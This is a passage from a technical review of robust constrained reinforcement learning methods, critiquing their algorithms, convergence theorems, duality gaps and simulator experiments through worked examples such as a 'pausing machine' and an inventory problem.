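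Russel and colleagues tested the algorithm on a standard inventory problem. The state is the stock level, the decision is how much to order, and demand is normally distributed. They drew 100 samples of the true transitions for each state-action pair, built L1 balls around the resulting estimates and used a discount factor of 0.99. They compared three policies: an ordinary one, a robust one without constraints and a robust constrained one.

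Their results consist of one plot of returns. The ordinary policy earned slightly more than the two robust ones, as expected, and the robust constrained policy earned more than the robust unconstrained one. The second result is suspicious because a constraint only removes policies from consideration, so it can't raise the best possible worst-case reward. Either training stopped short of the optimum in at least one case, or the plotted returns don't measure the worst case.

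The paper doesn't report what the constraint was in this problem or how often any policy broke it. It also doesn't include a constrained but non-robust policy for comparison, so we can't tell whether robustness helps a policy stay within its budget. The test therefore shows little more than that the algorithm can produce a working inventory policy.

The stated confidence level is off as well. The radius for a pair with $n$ samples is

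$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}},$$

for $S$ states and $A$ actions. In this formula $\delta$ is the permitted probability that the true kernel lies outside the set. Russel and colleagues treat it as the probability of success and set it to 0.9, which guarantees only 10% confidence. The slip makes little difference to the set itself. With 10 states and 10 actions, the radius is 0.48 for $\delta=0.9$ and 0.53 for $\delta=0.1$.

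### Lyapunov shaping and a convergence theorem

A year later, the same group revised the algorithm in *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and Van Baar, 2021). The revision treats cost as a negative reward, so both worst cases are minima, and the policy and multiplier updates now move in the right direction. However, the paper requires the total of these negative rewards to be at least a non-negative threshold. If costs are never negative, this is possible only when the threshold is zero. In the convention used here, the threshold should be $-b$.

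They also keep the single kernel, and add the option of using whichever of the two gives the higher objective value. This is the more optimistic choice, so it is hard to reconcile with planning for the worst case.

The new theorem states that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy as the number of episodes grows. Besides standard conditions on step sizes and noise, it assumes that for each fixed multiplier the policy converges to the same point wherever it starts, and that this point moves gradually as the multiplier changes.

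The second assumption fails in simple cases. In the earlier one-state example with a fast and a slow action, the best policy jumps from always fast to always slow as the multiplier passes 0.6, and the constrained optimum lies in between. The same happens whenever the budget forces the best policy to randomise, because at almost every fixed multiplier some deterministic policy does best. The theorem therefore leaves out many of the problems in which the budget matters. (Russel and colleagues also cite a proof that the Lagrangian has no duality gap, but that proof is for a single kernel.)

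The paper's other contribution uses Lyapunov functions, which come from control theory. A Lyapunov function $\mathbb{V}(s)$ is zero at a desired state, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system runs. If such a function exists, a system that starts near the desired state stays near it. The designer has to supply the function, which for a robot that should stand upright might be its energy relative to the upright position.

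Russel and colleagues use it in two ways. If the problem has no other constraint, the increase in $\mathbb{V}$ at each step becomes the cost, with a budget of zero. They conclude that the resulting policy is Lyapunov stable, but this doesn't follow, because Lyapunov's condition applies at every step and the budget limits only the expected total. Without discounting, the increases add up to the final value of $\mathbb{V}$ minus the initial one, so a policy may stray far from the desired state in between and still meet the budget.

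If the problem already has a constraint, they add the decrease in $\mathbb{V}$ to the reward instead:

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\mathbb{V}(s)-\mathbb{V}(s').$$

This is a form of reward shaping, which gives the learner early credit for moving in a promising direction. Without it, an inventory or navigation policy may have to act for a long time before it receives any reward for making progress.

Shaping is safe only if it leaves the best policy unchanged. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that the second term has to be $\gamma\mathbb{V}(s')$ to ensure this. The discounted bonuses then cancel along the episode and leave only $\mathbb{V}(s_0)$ under any policy. The argument carries over to an RCMDP because the bonuses cancel under every kernel and the costs do not change. Russel and colleagues leave out the $\gamma$ and prove their result for $\gamma=1$.

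With discounting, the omission can change which action is best. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, the agent earns 0.5 per step by staying in a state with $\mathbb{V}=10$, and it can move to the desired state, where it earns nothing. Without shaping, staying is worth 5 and moving is worth 0. With their bonus, staying is still worth 5 but moving is worth 10. Restoring the factor $\gamma$ makes staying worth 15 and moving worth 10, so staying is again better by 5. Russel and colleagues report that shaping sped up convergence on three problem domains, though the main text gives no figures.

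### Was the gradient wrong?

Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, made a more basic criticism. The 2020 update treats the worst kernel as fixed, but that kernel changes with the policy parameters. They concluded that the update isn't the gradient of the worst-case value and has no convergence guarantee.

The first half of this criticism is mostly mistaken. Suppose a policy takes action 1 with probability $x$ and action 2 otherwise. The actions succeed with probabilities $0.5+u$ and $0.5+v$, where $u$ and $v$ are unknown and $u^2+v^2\le 0.01$. The worst $u$ and $v$ do depend on $x$, because an error does more damage to the action that the policy uses more. The worst-case probability of success is

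$$0.5-0.1\sqrt{x^2+(1-x)^2},$$

and its slope at $x=0.8$ is about $-0.073$. Now hold $u$ and $v$ fixed at their worst values for $x=0.8$, which are $-0.097$ and $-0.024$. The slope is $u-v$, again about $-0.073$.

By the envelope theorem, also known as Danskin's theorem, a small permitted shift in the kernel at the minimum has no first-order effect on the value, so the gradient can ignore it. For the L1 balls that Russel and colleagues used, the worst distribution depends only on how the next states rank by value, so it doesn't change at all until two of them swap ranks.

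The theorem requires a unique worst kernel. In Grand-Clément's example with two actions that have opposite effects, the worst-case chance of reaching the good state is the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$, which has a sharp peak at $x=0.5$, where many kernels are equally bad. The slope is $1$ under one extreme kernel and $-1$ under the other, so an algorithm with fixed steps keeps jumping over the peak. Wang and colleagues were right that the earlier paper had not dealt with convergence in such cases, but the gradient's actual error was that it evaluated the cost under the reward's worst kernel.

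### A primal-dual method for contamination sets

Wang and colleagues gave the reward and the cost separate worst cases, and worked out a full algorithm for contamination sets. With 10% contamination, the worst-case reward value of a policy satisfies

$$v(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\Big(0.9\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')+0.1\min_{s'}v(s')\Big)\Big].$$

A program can learn the value tables for both reward and cost from ordinary experience of the nominal system, without simulating an adversarial kernel. After each observed step, it moves its reward estimate for the current state towards the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times a blend of 90% the observed next state's value and 10% the lowest value in the table. If the observed next state is worth 10, the lowest value is 0 and $\gamma=0.9$, the target is the immediate reward plus 8.1. The cost update has the same form but uses the immediate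 cost and the highest value in the cost table.

The minimum makes the value function kinked, so Wang and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation,

$$-\frac{1}{\sigma}\log\sum_{s'}e^{-\sigma v(s')},$$

which lies below the true minimum by at most $\log(S)/\sigma$. For 100 states and $\sigma=50$, the error is at most 0.09. The algorithm then alternates between raising the smoothed Lagrangian by changing the policy and lowering it by changing the multiplier. Hence the name primal-dual: the policy is the primal variable and the multiplier the dual one.

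Their theorem shows convergence to stationary points of this Lagrangian, which are pairs of a policy and a multiplier where no small change in either one gives a first-order improvement. A stationary point need not be optimal, and whether an algorithm can reach a good one depends on more than its gradients.

The pausing machine shows the difficulty, although its uncertainty set is an interval. With separate worst kernels, its Lagrangian is

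$$L(x,\lambda)=\frac{2}{1+0.375x}-\lambda\Big(\frac{2}{1+0.125x}-\frac{17}{9}\Big).$$

For any multiplier between about 2.01 and 3, this function of $x$ is high at both ends and dips in the middle. Suppose the policy adapts quickly and the multiplier slowly, as in the 2020 algorithm. The policy starts by never pausing, which gives a cost of 2, above the budget, so the multiplier rises. The policy doesn't change until the multiplier passes 3, and then it moves to requesting a pause at every running step. This lowers the cost to 1.778, below the budget, so the multiplier falls. At about 2.01 the policy returns to never pausing, and the cycle repeats.

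The correct answer, $x=8/17$, is a stationary point of the Lagrangian when the multiplier is 2.43. But it lies at the bottom of the dip, so gradient ascent on the policy moves away from it.

Reversing the speeds solves this particular problem. The multiplier now reacts almost at once, with a cap somewhat above 3, and the policy moves slowly. When the cost exceeds the budget, the multiplier jumps to the cap and the policy pauses a little more. When the cost is below the budget, the multiplier drops to zero and the policy pauses a little less. With shrinking steps, $x$ converges to $8/17$. The 2020 schedule relies on the policy finding its best response to each multiplier value. Here the right policy is not the best response to any multiplier value, so the algorithm may find the Lagrangian's optimum and still have the wrong policy.

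### A worst kernel for the whole Lagrangian

*Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient* (Bossens, 2023) returns to using one kernel, and its first algorithm looks for the one that minimises $R-\lambda C$, the part of the Lagrangian that depends on the kernel. The earlier algorithm protected either the reward or the cost, so it could leave the one at risk unprotected. Russel and colleagues had already written a robust Bellman equation for the combined reward $R-\lambda C$. They used it in their pseudocode for an actor-critic, a variant that learns state values alongside the policy, but the pseudocode has no step for updating the multiplier.

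On the pausing machine, reward and cost are equal, so $R-\lambda C = (1-\lambda)R$. The worst kernel is $e=0.75$, where the reward is lowest, when the multiplier $\lambda$ is below 1, and $e=0.25$, where the cost is highest, when it is above 1. The adversary therefore targets the constraint once $\lambda$ exceeds 1, which the original algorithm's adversary never does.

The method still solves a more lenient problem than the RCMDP. On the machine, its Lagrangian bound on the reward is lowest, at 1.889, when the multiplier is exactly 1 and every value of $e$ is equally bad. The best policy that meets the robust constraint can guarantee only 1.7. A safeguard requiring little computation would be to evaluate the cost separately, under its own worst kernel, whenever the multiplier changes and again before deployment.

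Bossens's second algorithm changes how the adversary learns. In an L1 ball, the worst distribution gives all the moved probability to the next state with the lowest estimated value. If the two lowest estimates are close, a little noise can swap their order and make all that probability jump from one state to the other, so the policy has to learn in a simulator whose transition probabilities keep changing abruptly.

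The adversarial version gives the kernel its own parameters $\phi$ and trains it by gradient descent. After an episode, it takes a small step in the direction

$$-\sum_t\gamma^{t}\,(g_t-\lambda h_t)\,\nabla_\phi\log P_\phi(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

subject to staying in the uncertainty set. This is the policy update with its sign reversed and with next states in place of actions. The kernel now drifts towards the worst case over many episodes. The price is that at any given moment it may be some way short of the worst, so the cost measured during training may be too low.

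Bossens tested both algorithms on inventory management and a navigation task with safety constraints, using perturbed transitions. Both were competitive with the original algorithm and with versions that lacked the robustness or the constraint, and the adversarial one was among the top two in every test. This is better evidence than the 2020 plot because it includes the baselines missing there, but a ranking doesn't show whether the top algorithm stayed within its constraint budget under the worst kernel. Bossens also derived the gradients for the policy and the adversary. Following them may lead to a local solution, but isn't guaranteed to find an optimum.

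### Mirror descent for the policy and the adversary

Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, kept the learning adversary and changed the steps. Mirror descent is gradient descent with a penalty for moving away from the current point, where the designer can choose how to measure distance. For probabilities, a natural measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The policy update then amounts to

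$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total of reward minus priced cost after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. If two actions start at 50% each, their $Q$ values differ by 1 and $\alpha=1$, the better action's probability rises to 73%. No probability ever becomes negative, and none drops abruptly to zero.

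In each round, the algorithm takes several such steps on the policy with the kernel fixed, then several mirror steps on the kernel in the opposite direction, and then updates the multiplier. The uncertainty set must be rectangular. It can be a set of transition tables, such as one defined by L1 balls, or a set of parameters for a parametric kernel, such as a mixture of normal distributions.

Their objective is more demanding than the one in Bossens's earlier work, although it also uses one kernel. It is

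$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[R(\pi,P)-\lambda(C(\pi,P)-b)\big].$$

Here the adversary chooses the kernel and the multiplier together. If any kernel pushes the cost over budget, the adversary can choose that kernel and make the objective arbitrarily low by increasing the multiplier. If no kernel does, its best multiplier is zero and only the worst-case reward remains. The problem is therefore exactly the RCMDP. The lenient version differs because it fixes the multiplier before the adversary picks a kernel. An algorithm that changes its multiplier gradually falls somewhere between the two.

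When the algorithm has to estimate values from samples, its error after $T$ iterations is of order $1/T^{1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, so reducing the error tenfold takes roughly a thousand times as many iterations. The algorithm runs simulations from every state-action pair under the current adversarial kernel, so it needs a simulator that can start anywhere and whose transition probabilities can be adjusted. The analysis also prescribes tiny steps. For one constraint and a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty $\alpha$ is about 1,620, so an advantage of 1 in $Q$ changes the ratio between two actions' probabilities by about 0.06% per round.

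Convergence is faster when the gradients are exact and the multiplier is fixed. The error in the robust Lagrangian then shrinks in proportion to $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of rounds, but the constant includes a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^6$, which is a million when $\gamma=0.9$.

The proof of this faster rate has a weak step. It treats the policy after $k$ rounds as the result of $k$ steps of ordinary gradient descent against the final kernel, started from some suitable point, and then applies the known rate for ordinary gradient descent. The same argument would apply to a policy that never changed, because for any $k$ there is a starting point from which gradient descent reaches that policy in $k$ steps. The rate's constant depends on the starting point and must get worse as that point recedes, so the bound need not shrink as $k$ grows. The analysis with samples adapts a different method,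 designed for constrained MDPs with one kernel.

In theory, the rate is exponential if the objective includes an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its actions random. But the proof uses the same weak step, and the limit is the best policy for the altered objective. The bonus does remove the jumps that undermined the 2021 theorem. In the one-state example, with an entropy weight of 0.1, the probability of going fast falls smoothly as the multiplier rises and equals the desired 30% at a multiplier of about 0.685.

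All these rates describe progress towards an optimum, whereas Wang and colleagues claimed only to reach a stationary point. Finding the best policy for an RCMDP is NP-hard in general, so such a rate can hold on every problem only if its constants grow very large on the hard ones.

Bossens and Nitanda report significant improvements over baseline policy optimisation algorithms in robustness tests, and benefits from mirror descent in ordinary training with and without constraints. Robustness tests like these cover only the perturbations the experimenter picks, so they can miss the worst one. For example, a tester who tried the pausing machine only at $e=0.5$ and $e=0.75$ would pass the nominal policy, which goes over budget at $e=0.25$.

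## Continuous control and other large problems

Computing a worst case is manageable when a program can list the states and store a next-state distribution for every action in each of them. A walking robot's states can't be listed because they consist of continuous quantities such as joint angles and speeds. A standard simulated two-legged walker has 18 of these quantities, and rounding each to ten levels would still give $10^{18}$ states. Neural networks can represent policies and value functions for problems of this size, but they don't provide a way to search an uncertainty set. Researchers have therefore approximated the search, and they mostly have to test by experiment whether the resulting policies keep their constraints.

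### Three simulators in place of a set

Mankowitz and colleagues replaced the uncertainty set with three versions of each simulator: the nominal version and two with a changed physical property, such as a heavier pole. The agent acts only in the nominal version. At every step, the program also simulates the same action from the same state in the other two versions and stores all three next states.

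Two networks, called critics, estimate future reward and future cost. Suppose the three next states have estimated future rewards of 50, 47 and 40, and estimated future costs of 2, 3 and 2.5. With $\gamma=0.99$, the reward critic's target is the immediate reward plus 39.6, which uses the lowest reward estimate, from the third simulator. The cost critic's target is the immediate cost plus 2.97, which uses the highest cost estimate, from the second. The rest is an ordinary Lagrangian method that uses these worst-case estimates.

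Picking the worst simulator at every step amounts to using a rectangular set. The pole can be heavy at one step and light at the next, so exact critics would be at least as pessimistic as the worst of the three simulators. The trained critics, however, learn only from states that the agent reaches in the nominal simulator. If a heavier pole would gradually take the cart to very different states, the critics have to extrapolate. In one walker task, the multiplier stayed above zero even though the policy met the constraint in the nominal simulator. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute this to the other simulators, where the agent never runs a full episode and may still violate the constraint.

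They built the method into two existing algorithms for continuous control, D4PG and DMPO, and tested it on six tasks. A cart swings up a pole in three of them, a two-legged robot walks in two, and a four-legged robot walks in one. Each task varies one property: the damping of the cart or of the pole's joint, the pole's mass, or the length of a shin, thigh or torso. They then ran each trained policy in nine or ten versions of the simulator that weren't used for training, and the table gives averages over these versions. The highest possible return is 1,000. The overshoot is how far the average cost in an episode exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't.

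| Training method | Return, D4PG | Overshoot, D4PG | Return, DMPO | Overshoot, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained, not robust | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Robust for the reward only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Robust for the constraint only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Robust for both | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Making the constraint robust reduces the overshoot by roughly 40%, while making only the reward robust hardly changes it. The remaining overshoot, 0.10 on average, is still large, since the limit was 0.1 or 0.115 in five of the six tasks and 0.7 in the other. The differences in return are less certain. With D4PG, making both the reward and the constraint robust raised the return by 61, less than the reported spread of either figure. A D4PG variant that averaged the reward over the simulators and took the worst case only for the cost did nearly as well, with a return of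 723 and an overshoot of 0.12.

These overshoots don't contradict the guarantee of an RCMDP, because none of the tests used a kernel in the uncertainty set. Only 16 of the 55 test values fall between the lowest and highest values used in training. The four-legged robot, for example, trained with shin lengths from 0.25 to 0.70 and was tested with lengths from 0.85 to 1.20. Even the 16 values within the training range are outside the uncertainty set, which contains only three simulators. None of the three has a pole mass of 0.35, for example. The averages therefore measure how well the policies generalise, not whether the guarantee holds for the kernels it covers.

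### A trust region for the worst case

The multiplier also makes training unstable, as the cycling on the pausing machine showed. Sun, He and colleagues (2024) avoid using a multiplier in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*. Their algorithm, robust constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), extends methods that limit how much each update can change the policy.

Under a single kernel, the gain from switching from policy $\pi$ to $\pi'$ is

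$$R(\pi',P)-R(\pi,P)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big],$$

where the advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than the old policy's average in state $s$. The expectation is over the states that the new policy visits and the actions it takes there. Before the update, the program has data only on the states that the old policy visits. If the two policies are close, these are nearly the same, so the program maximises the advantage over the old policy's states and keeps the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policies below a limit $\delta$. The permitted neighbourhood is called the trust region.

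With an uncertainty set, the worst kernel also changes when the policy does. Let $P'$ be the worst kernel for the new policy. The old policy earns at least its worst-case value under $P'$, so the gain in worst-case reward is at least $R(\pi',P')-R(\pi,P')$. Because $P'$ is unknown until $\pi'$ is chosen, Sun and colleagues use the old policy's worst kernel instead. This holds the kernel fixed during the update, which they criticise the 2020 algorithms for doing. The substitution is accurate to first order when the worst kernel is unique, as the envelope theorem suggests.

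Each round of RCPO first uses gradient descent to find the worst kernel for the reward and, separately, the worst kernel for the cost. It then improves the reward within the trust region, ignoring the constraint. Finally, it projects the policy onto the nearest one that meets a linear approximation of the cost constraint. This projection can correct a policy that already violates the constraint. An earlier method that handled reward and constraint in one step could have no permitted update for such a policy.

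The pausing machine shows the advantage of this. The nominal policy requests a pause with probability $x=0.235$ and has a worst-case cost of 1.943, against a budget of 1.889. Near that policy, each increase of 0.1 in $x$ lowers the worst-case cost by about 0.024, so the projection raises $x$ to about 0.464, where the cost is 1.890. A second round raises $x$ to the correct answer, 0.471, and further rounds leave it unchanged.

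As printed, the projection leaves out the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ in front of the expected advantage, though the one-step version in the same paper includes it. Sun and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.995 in their largest test, which makes the missing factor 200. When a policy is slightly under budget, the projection could then allow an update whose predicted cost is far over budget, unless the trust region prevented it.

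### How much the bounds promise

Sun and colleagues describe their theory as a guarantee of worst-case reward improvement. For a policy that meets the constraint, the change in worst-case reward from one round to the next is at least

$$-\frac{M}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{2\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|}}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2}}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $\epsilon$ is the size of the largest average advantage of the new policy in any state, and $M\ge 1$ measures how much the visited states can differ between kernels. The expression is never positive, so it limits how much reward a round can lose but doesn't ensure that the reward rises.

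The limit is also very loose. With two actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $\delta=0.01$ and the most favourable values $M=1$ and $\epsilon=0$, it allows a loss of 200, even though rewards in the model lie between 0 and 1 and the total can never exceed 10. $\delta$ would have to be under 0.00000025 to bring the permitted loss below 1. The corresponding bound on the constraint violation is 50% larger. The proof relies only on the new policy being close to the old one, so the same bounds would hold for a small step in a random direction.

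For continuous states, the program represents the adversarial kernel with a limited number of parameters, for example as a mixture of normal distributions. The theorem assumes that this representation comes within a stated error of the true worst case, and that error adds directly to the possible constraint violation.

The experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. On small problems, Sun and colleagues used uncertainty sets based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, with radii of 0.1 or 0.15. They compared RCPO with two constrained methods that ignore model error, an unconstrained robust method, and the version of Mankowitz and colleagues' method that makes both reward and constraint robust. Only RCPO met the constraint in a game of repeated bets and on a small frozen lake with holes. In the betting game, its reward was also close to the best possible, which the unconstrained robust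 method achieved. All five methods met the constraint on a chain of 40 states, so that problem is little use for comparing their safety.

In the larger test, Point Gather, a simulated robot must collect green apples while limiting how many red ones it picks up. With noise added to the environment, RCPO got much more reward than three constrained methods that ignore model error, and still met the constraint. The comparison didn't include any other robust method, so it is stronger evidence for allowing for model error than for RCPO's way of doing it.

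Several of the same researchers had already applied robust constrained learning to a practical problem. Sun and colleagues cite ROCOMA as one application. Sihong He and colleagues published this method in 2023 for rebalancing electric vehicles in an autonomous taxi service, which means moving idle vehicles to where the service will need them. Exact methods are impractical at this scale because 100 identical vehicles can be spread over ten districts in more than four trillion ways, even ignoring battery charge.

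### Risk measures instead of an adversary

Training an adversarial kernel adds a second learning problem, and an adversary that intervenes on a physical system can be dangerous. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both problems by starting with a probability distribution over models. For each state and action, the designer specifies which next-state distributions are possible and how likely each one is. This makes the expected future cost uncertain, so a risk measure summarises it in one number that gives more weight to bad outcomes. They apply such a measure at every step of the Bellman equation, to the cost and, with the sign reversed, to the reward.

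Suppose four equally likely models give expected future costs of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The average is 3. The risk measure CVaR, taken over the worst half, is the average of 3 and 6, or 4.5. A worst-case problem gives the same result if an adversary can change the models' probabilities but can't more than double any of them, because the adversary would put 50% on each of the two worst models.

This works for every coherent risk measure, meaning one that satisfies four conditions. The first two, convexity and scaling in proportion to the costs, make the risk the largest of a family of weighted sums of the costs under the different models. The third is that raising the cost under any model never lowers the risk, so the weights can't be negative. The fourth is that adding 1 to every cost adds 1 to the risk, so the weights sum to one. The weights are therefore probabilities, and the risk is the highest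 expected cost over a set of probability distributions. Queeney and Benosman prove that this equivalence extends from a single step to the whole run if the distribution over models is rectangular.

Queeney and Benosman use measures in which an outcome's weight depends only on its rank, so the program doesn't have to search for the worst probabilities. It can sample several models, calculate the target value under each, sort the results and take a fixed weighted average. In the example, the weights from lowest to highest cost are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Their implementation collects data in a single training environment, where the agent's experience is the same as in ordinary training.

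The equivalent set may not include the individual models, though. Expected future cost is linear in the transition probabilities, so weighting several models gives the same result as using one model with averaged probabilities. The policy's guarantee therefore covers the averages that the risk measure allows.

On the pausing machine, suppose again that $e$ is equally likely to be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. CVaR for the worst third of the models uses $e=0.25$ for the cost and gives the fully robust policy. CVaR for the worst two thirds uses the average of 0.25 and 0.5, and the resulting policy requests a pause with probability 0.314. If the true value is 0.25, this policy has a cost of 1.925, which is over the budget. With no risk aversion, the method returns the nominal policy. The risk level thus sets where the method falls between averaging over the models and planning for the worst one, and a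 designer who wants every listed model covered has to use the worst-case setting.

### Moving the next state a short distance

Uncertainty sets that only reweight outcomes don't work well with deterministic simulators, which give a single next state. In that case, a set based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence contains only the nominal model, because it can't give probability to a state that the nominal model never reaches. An L1 ball is too loose, because it lets some probability move to the worst state, however far away that state is.

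Optimal transport measures the difference between two distributions by how much probability has to move and how far. An uncertainty set defined by this distance allows frequent small errors and rare large ones. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023), which Queeney also worked on, applies this idea to constrained problems. Suppose a robot's expected future cost rises by 5 for every metre closer it gets to a ledge, and the set's radius permits an average shift of 0.1 metres. The worst case then adds 0.5 to the expected future cost. A program can calculate this by shifting stored next states, without disturbing the robot while it collects data.

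### Fuz-RL and graded uncertainty

*Fuz-RL* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also weights outcomes by how bad they are, but it learns the weights. It divides the uncertainty set into rings at increasing distances from the nominal model, and a small network rates the rings in each state. In practice, each ring is a level of random noise added to the state, and the basic setting uses ten levels.

The ratings form a fuzzy measure, which gives every group of rings a value between 0 and 1. Unlike with a probability, a group's value can be more than the sum of its rings' values. Wan and colleagues chose this because several disturbances at once can do more damage than their separate effects combined. Suppose two rings each have a value of 0.3 but together have a value of 1, and the estimated future reward is 10 in the inner ring and 4 in the outer one. The Choquet integral, which takes the place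 of an average for fuzzy measures, gives the better outcome a weight of 0.3 and the worse one the remaining 0.7. The result is 5.8, between the plain average of 7 and the worst case of 4.

Wan and colleagues state that solving their problem is equivalent to solving an RCMDP. That requires the weights to be able to fall entirely on the worst ring. Giving every ring a positive value prevents this, although they argue that it ensures it. In the example, the better ring always keeps a weight of at least 0.3. In their own experiments, Fuz-RL also earned 2.17 times the return of a worst-case method on a simple system with a position and a velocity, which would be surprising if the two solved the same problem.

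The printed implementation is even milder. The network's ratings pass through a softmax, so they sum to one, which reduces the type of fuzzy measure that Wan and colleagues use to an ordinary probability distribution. The Choquet integral then becomes a weighted average with no built-in pessimism. The printed formula for the cost also gives negative weights to every ring except the one with the highest cost. The code may well differ, since the appendix mentions a sigmoid function instead of the softmax.

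Fuz-RL improved the policies in most tests, whatever its code computes. Wan and colleagues added it to three constrained algorithms and tested them on a simulated cart and pole and a simulated quadrotor, with noise in the observations, the actions or the physical parameters. When the quadrotor's mass and inertia varied, adding Fuz-RL to a standard Lagrangian method lowered the rate of constraint violations from 0.28 to 0.13 for hovering and from 0.58 to 0.38 for following a path. On a simulated power grid with ten generators, the improvement under changed dynamics was smaller, from 0.52 to 0.47.

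Wan and colleagues also ran Queeney and Benosman's risk-measure method on the cart and quadrotor tasks. Fuz-RL earned more reward in 30 of 36 comparisons. The paper reports that its violation rate was lower in 52.8% of them, but this includes ties. In the rounded figures, the rate was lower in 16, equal in 3 and higher in 17. On this evidence, Fuz-RL earns more reward than the risk-measure method but is no better at keeping the constraint.

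### Test conditions, seeds and hardware

The experiments differ in what they ask of a policy, as well as in the tasks.

| Experiments | Test conditions | Training runs per method | Physical hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mankowitz and colleagues | 16 of 55 values inside the training range | 5 | None |
| Sun and colleagues, small problems | Worst case over the training set | 5 | None |
| Sun and colleagues, Point Gather | Noise of unstated size | Not stated | None |
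| Wan and colleagues | Observation noise inside the training range; action and parameter noise of a different kind | 10, or 5 on some tasks | None |

If a policy exceeds its budget under a kernel in the training set, the algorithm has failed to solve the problem it was given. If the policy exceeds its budget under a kernel outside the set, the designer chose too small a set, and even a perfect algorithm might have produced a policy that did so. Mankowitz and colleagues report an average over both kinds of kernel, which can't separate the two failures. The amount of noise in Wan and colleagues' tests is uncertain, because the main text gives a maximum ten times as large as the appendix does.

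To test the guarantee itself, one would search the uncertainty set for the kernel that gives a finished policy the highest cost. This search is practical when the set varies a single physical property. For example, one could run the cart and pole at a hundred masses between 0.1 and 0.5 and report the worst result. Mankowitz and colleagues and Wan and colleagues instead report averages over a short list of conditions.

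Five training runs are also weak evidence of safety. If each run has a 20% chance of producing an unsafe policy, there is a 33% chance that five runs will all look safe, and an 11% chance that ten will. Repeating the training matters because a deployed policy is the result of one run.

All the experiments in the table used simulators, although researchers usually do this work because simulators differ from real machines. As and colleagues tested SPiDR on real machines, but SPiDR doesn't train against a worst kernel, so its success there is not direct evidence for the methods in this section.

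## The duality gap and the choice of policies

Most of the methods so far weight the cost by a multiplier and then look for a policy that does well under that weighting. For a single kernel this is sound because strong duality holds, meaning that at the right multiplier the highest value of the Lagrangian equals the constrained optimum. Researchers extended the approach to uncertainty sets in 2020 without knowing whether strong duality still held. Whether it does depends on which policies one allows.

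### Why the proof for one kernel breaks

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, explain the usual proof and where it fails. With one kernel, reward and cost share the policy's occupancy measure $\mu$, so the Lagrangian is

$$\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\big(r(s,a)-\lambda c(s,a)\big)+\lambda b.$$

The Lagrangian is linear in the occupancy measure $\mu$ for a fixed multiplier and linear in the multiplier for a fixed $\mu$, and the possible occupancy measures form a convex set. Under these conditions, Sion's minimax theorem lets us swap the maximum over policies and the minimum over multipliers without changing the value, which is strong duality.

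With an uncertainty set, a policy has one occupancy measure $\mu_R$ under the worst kernel for the reward and another, $\mu_C$, under the worst kernel for the cost. The Lagrangian becomes

$$\sum_{s,a}\mu_R(s,a)\,r(s,a)-\lambda\Big(\sum_{s,a}\mu_C(s,a)\,c(s,a)-b\Big).$$

This is still linear in the pair $(\mu_R,\mu_C)$, but the set of pairs that stationary policies produce need not be convex, because the average of two policies' pairs may not be the pair of any stationary policy.

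This happens in the pausing machine. Suppose a fair coin toss at the start of each episode chooses between a policy that never requests a pause and one that requests a pause at every running step. If $e$ is known, some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure as the coin toss. Its probability of requesting a pause is the share of running steps that fall in the always-pausing episodes, which is $1/(2+0.5e)$. That is $8/17$ at $e=0.25$, where the cost is highest, and $8/19$ at $e=0.75$, where the reward is lowest. The stationary policy with $x=8/17$ matches the coin toss on worst-case cost but guarantees less reward. The one with $x=8/19$ matches it on worst-case reward but costs 1.9 at $e=0.25$, over the budget of 1.889.

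Robust MDPs without constraints have strong duality between the policy and the kernel. Grand-Clément proves that some policy and some kernel are best responses to each other, so it makes no difference whether the policy or the adversary's kernel is chosen first. That result covers one objective with one adversary, so it doesn't help with the Lagrangian, which has a separate adversary for the cost.

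### The gap on the pausing machine

The machine's worst-case reward is $2/(1+0.375x)$ and its worst-case cost is $2/(1+0.125x)$. Eliminating $x$ gives the reward directly as a function of the cost:

$$R=\frac{C}{3-C},\qquad \tfrac{16}{9}\le C\le 2.$$

This curve bends upwards, so it lies below the straight line between its two ends. A line coming down from above can touch it only at an end, never at the point where the budget binds. (For a single known $e$, reward and cost are equal, the curve is a straight line, and the difficulty disappears.)

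The line that touches both ends has slope $27/11$, or about 2.45, which is the multiplier that minimizes the Lagrangian bound.

| Policy | Worst-case reward | Worst-case cost | Lagrangian at $\lambda=27/11$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never request a pause, $x=0$ | 2 | 2 | 1.727 |
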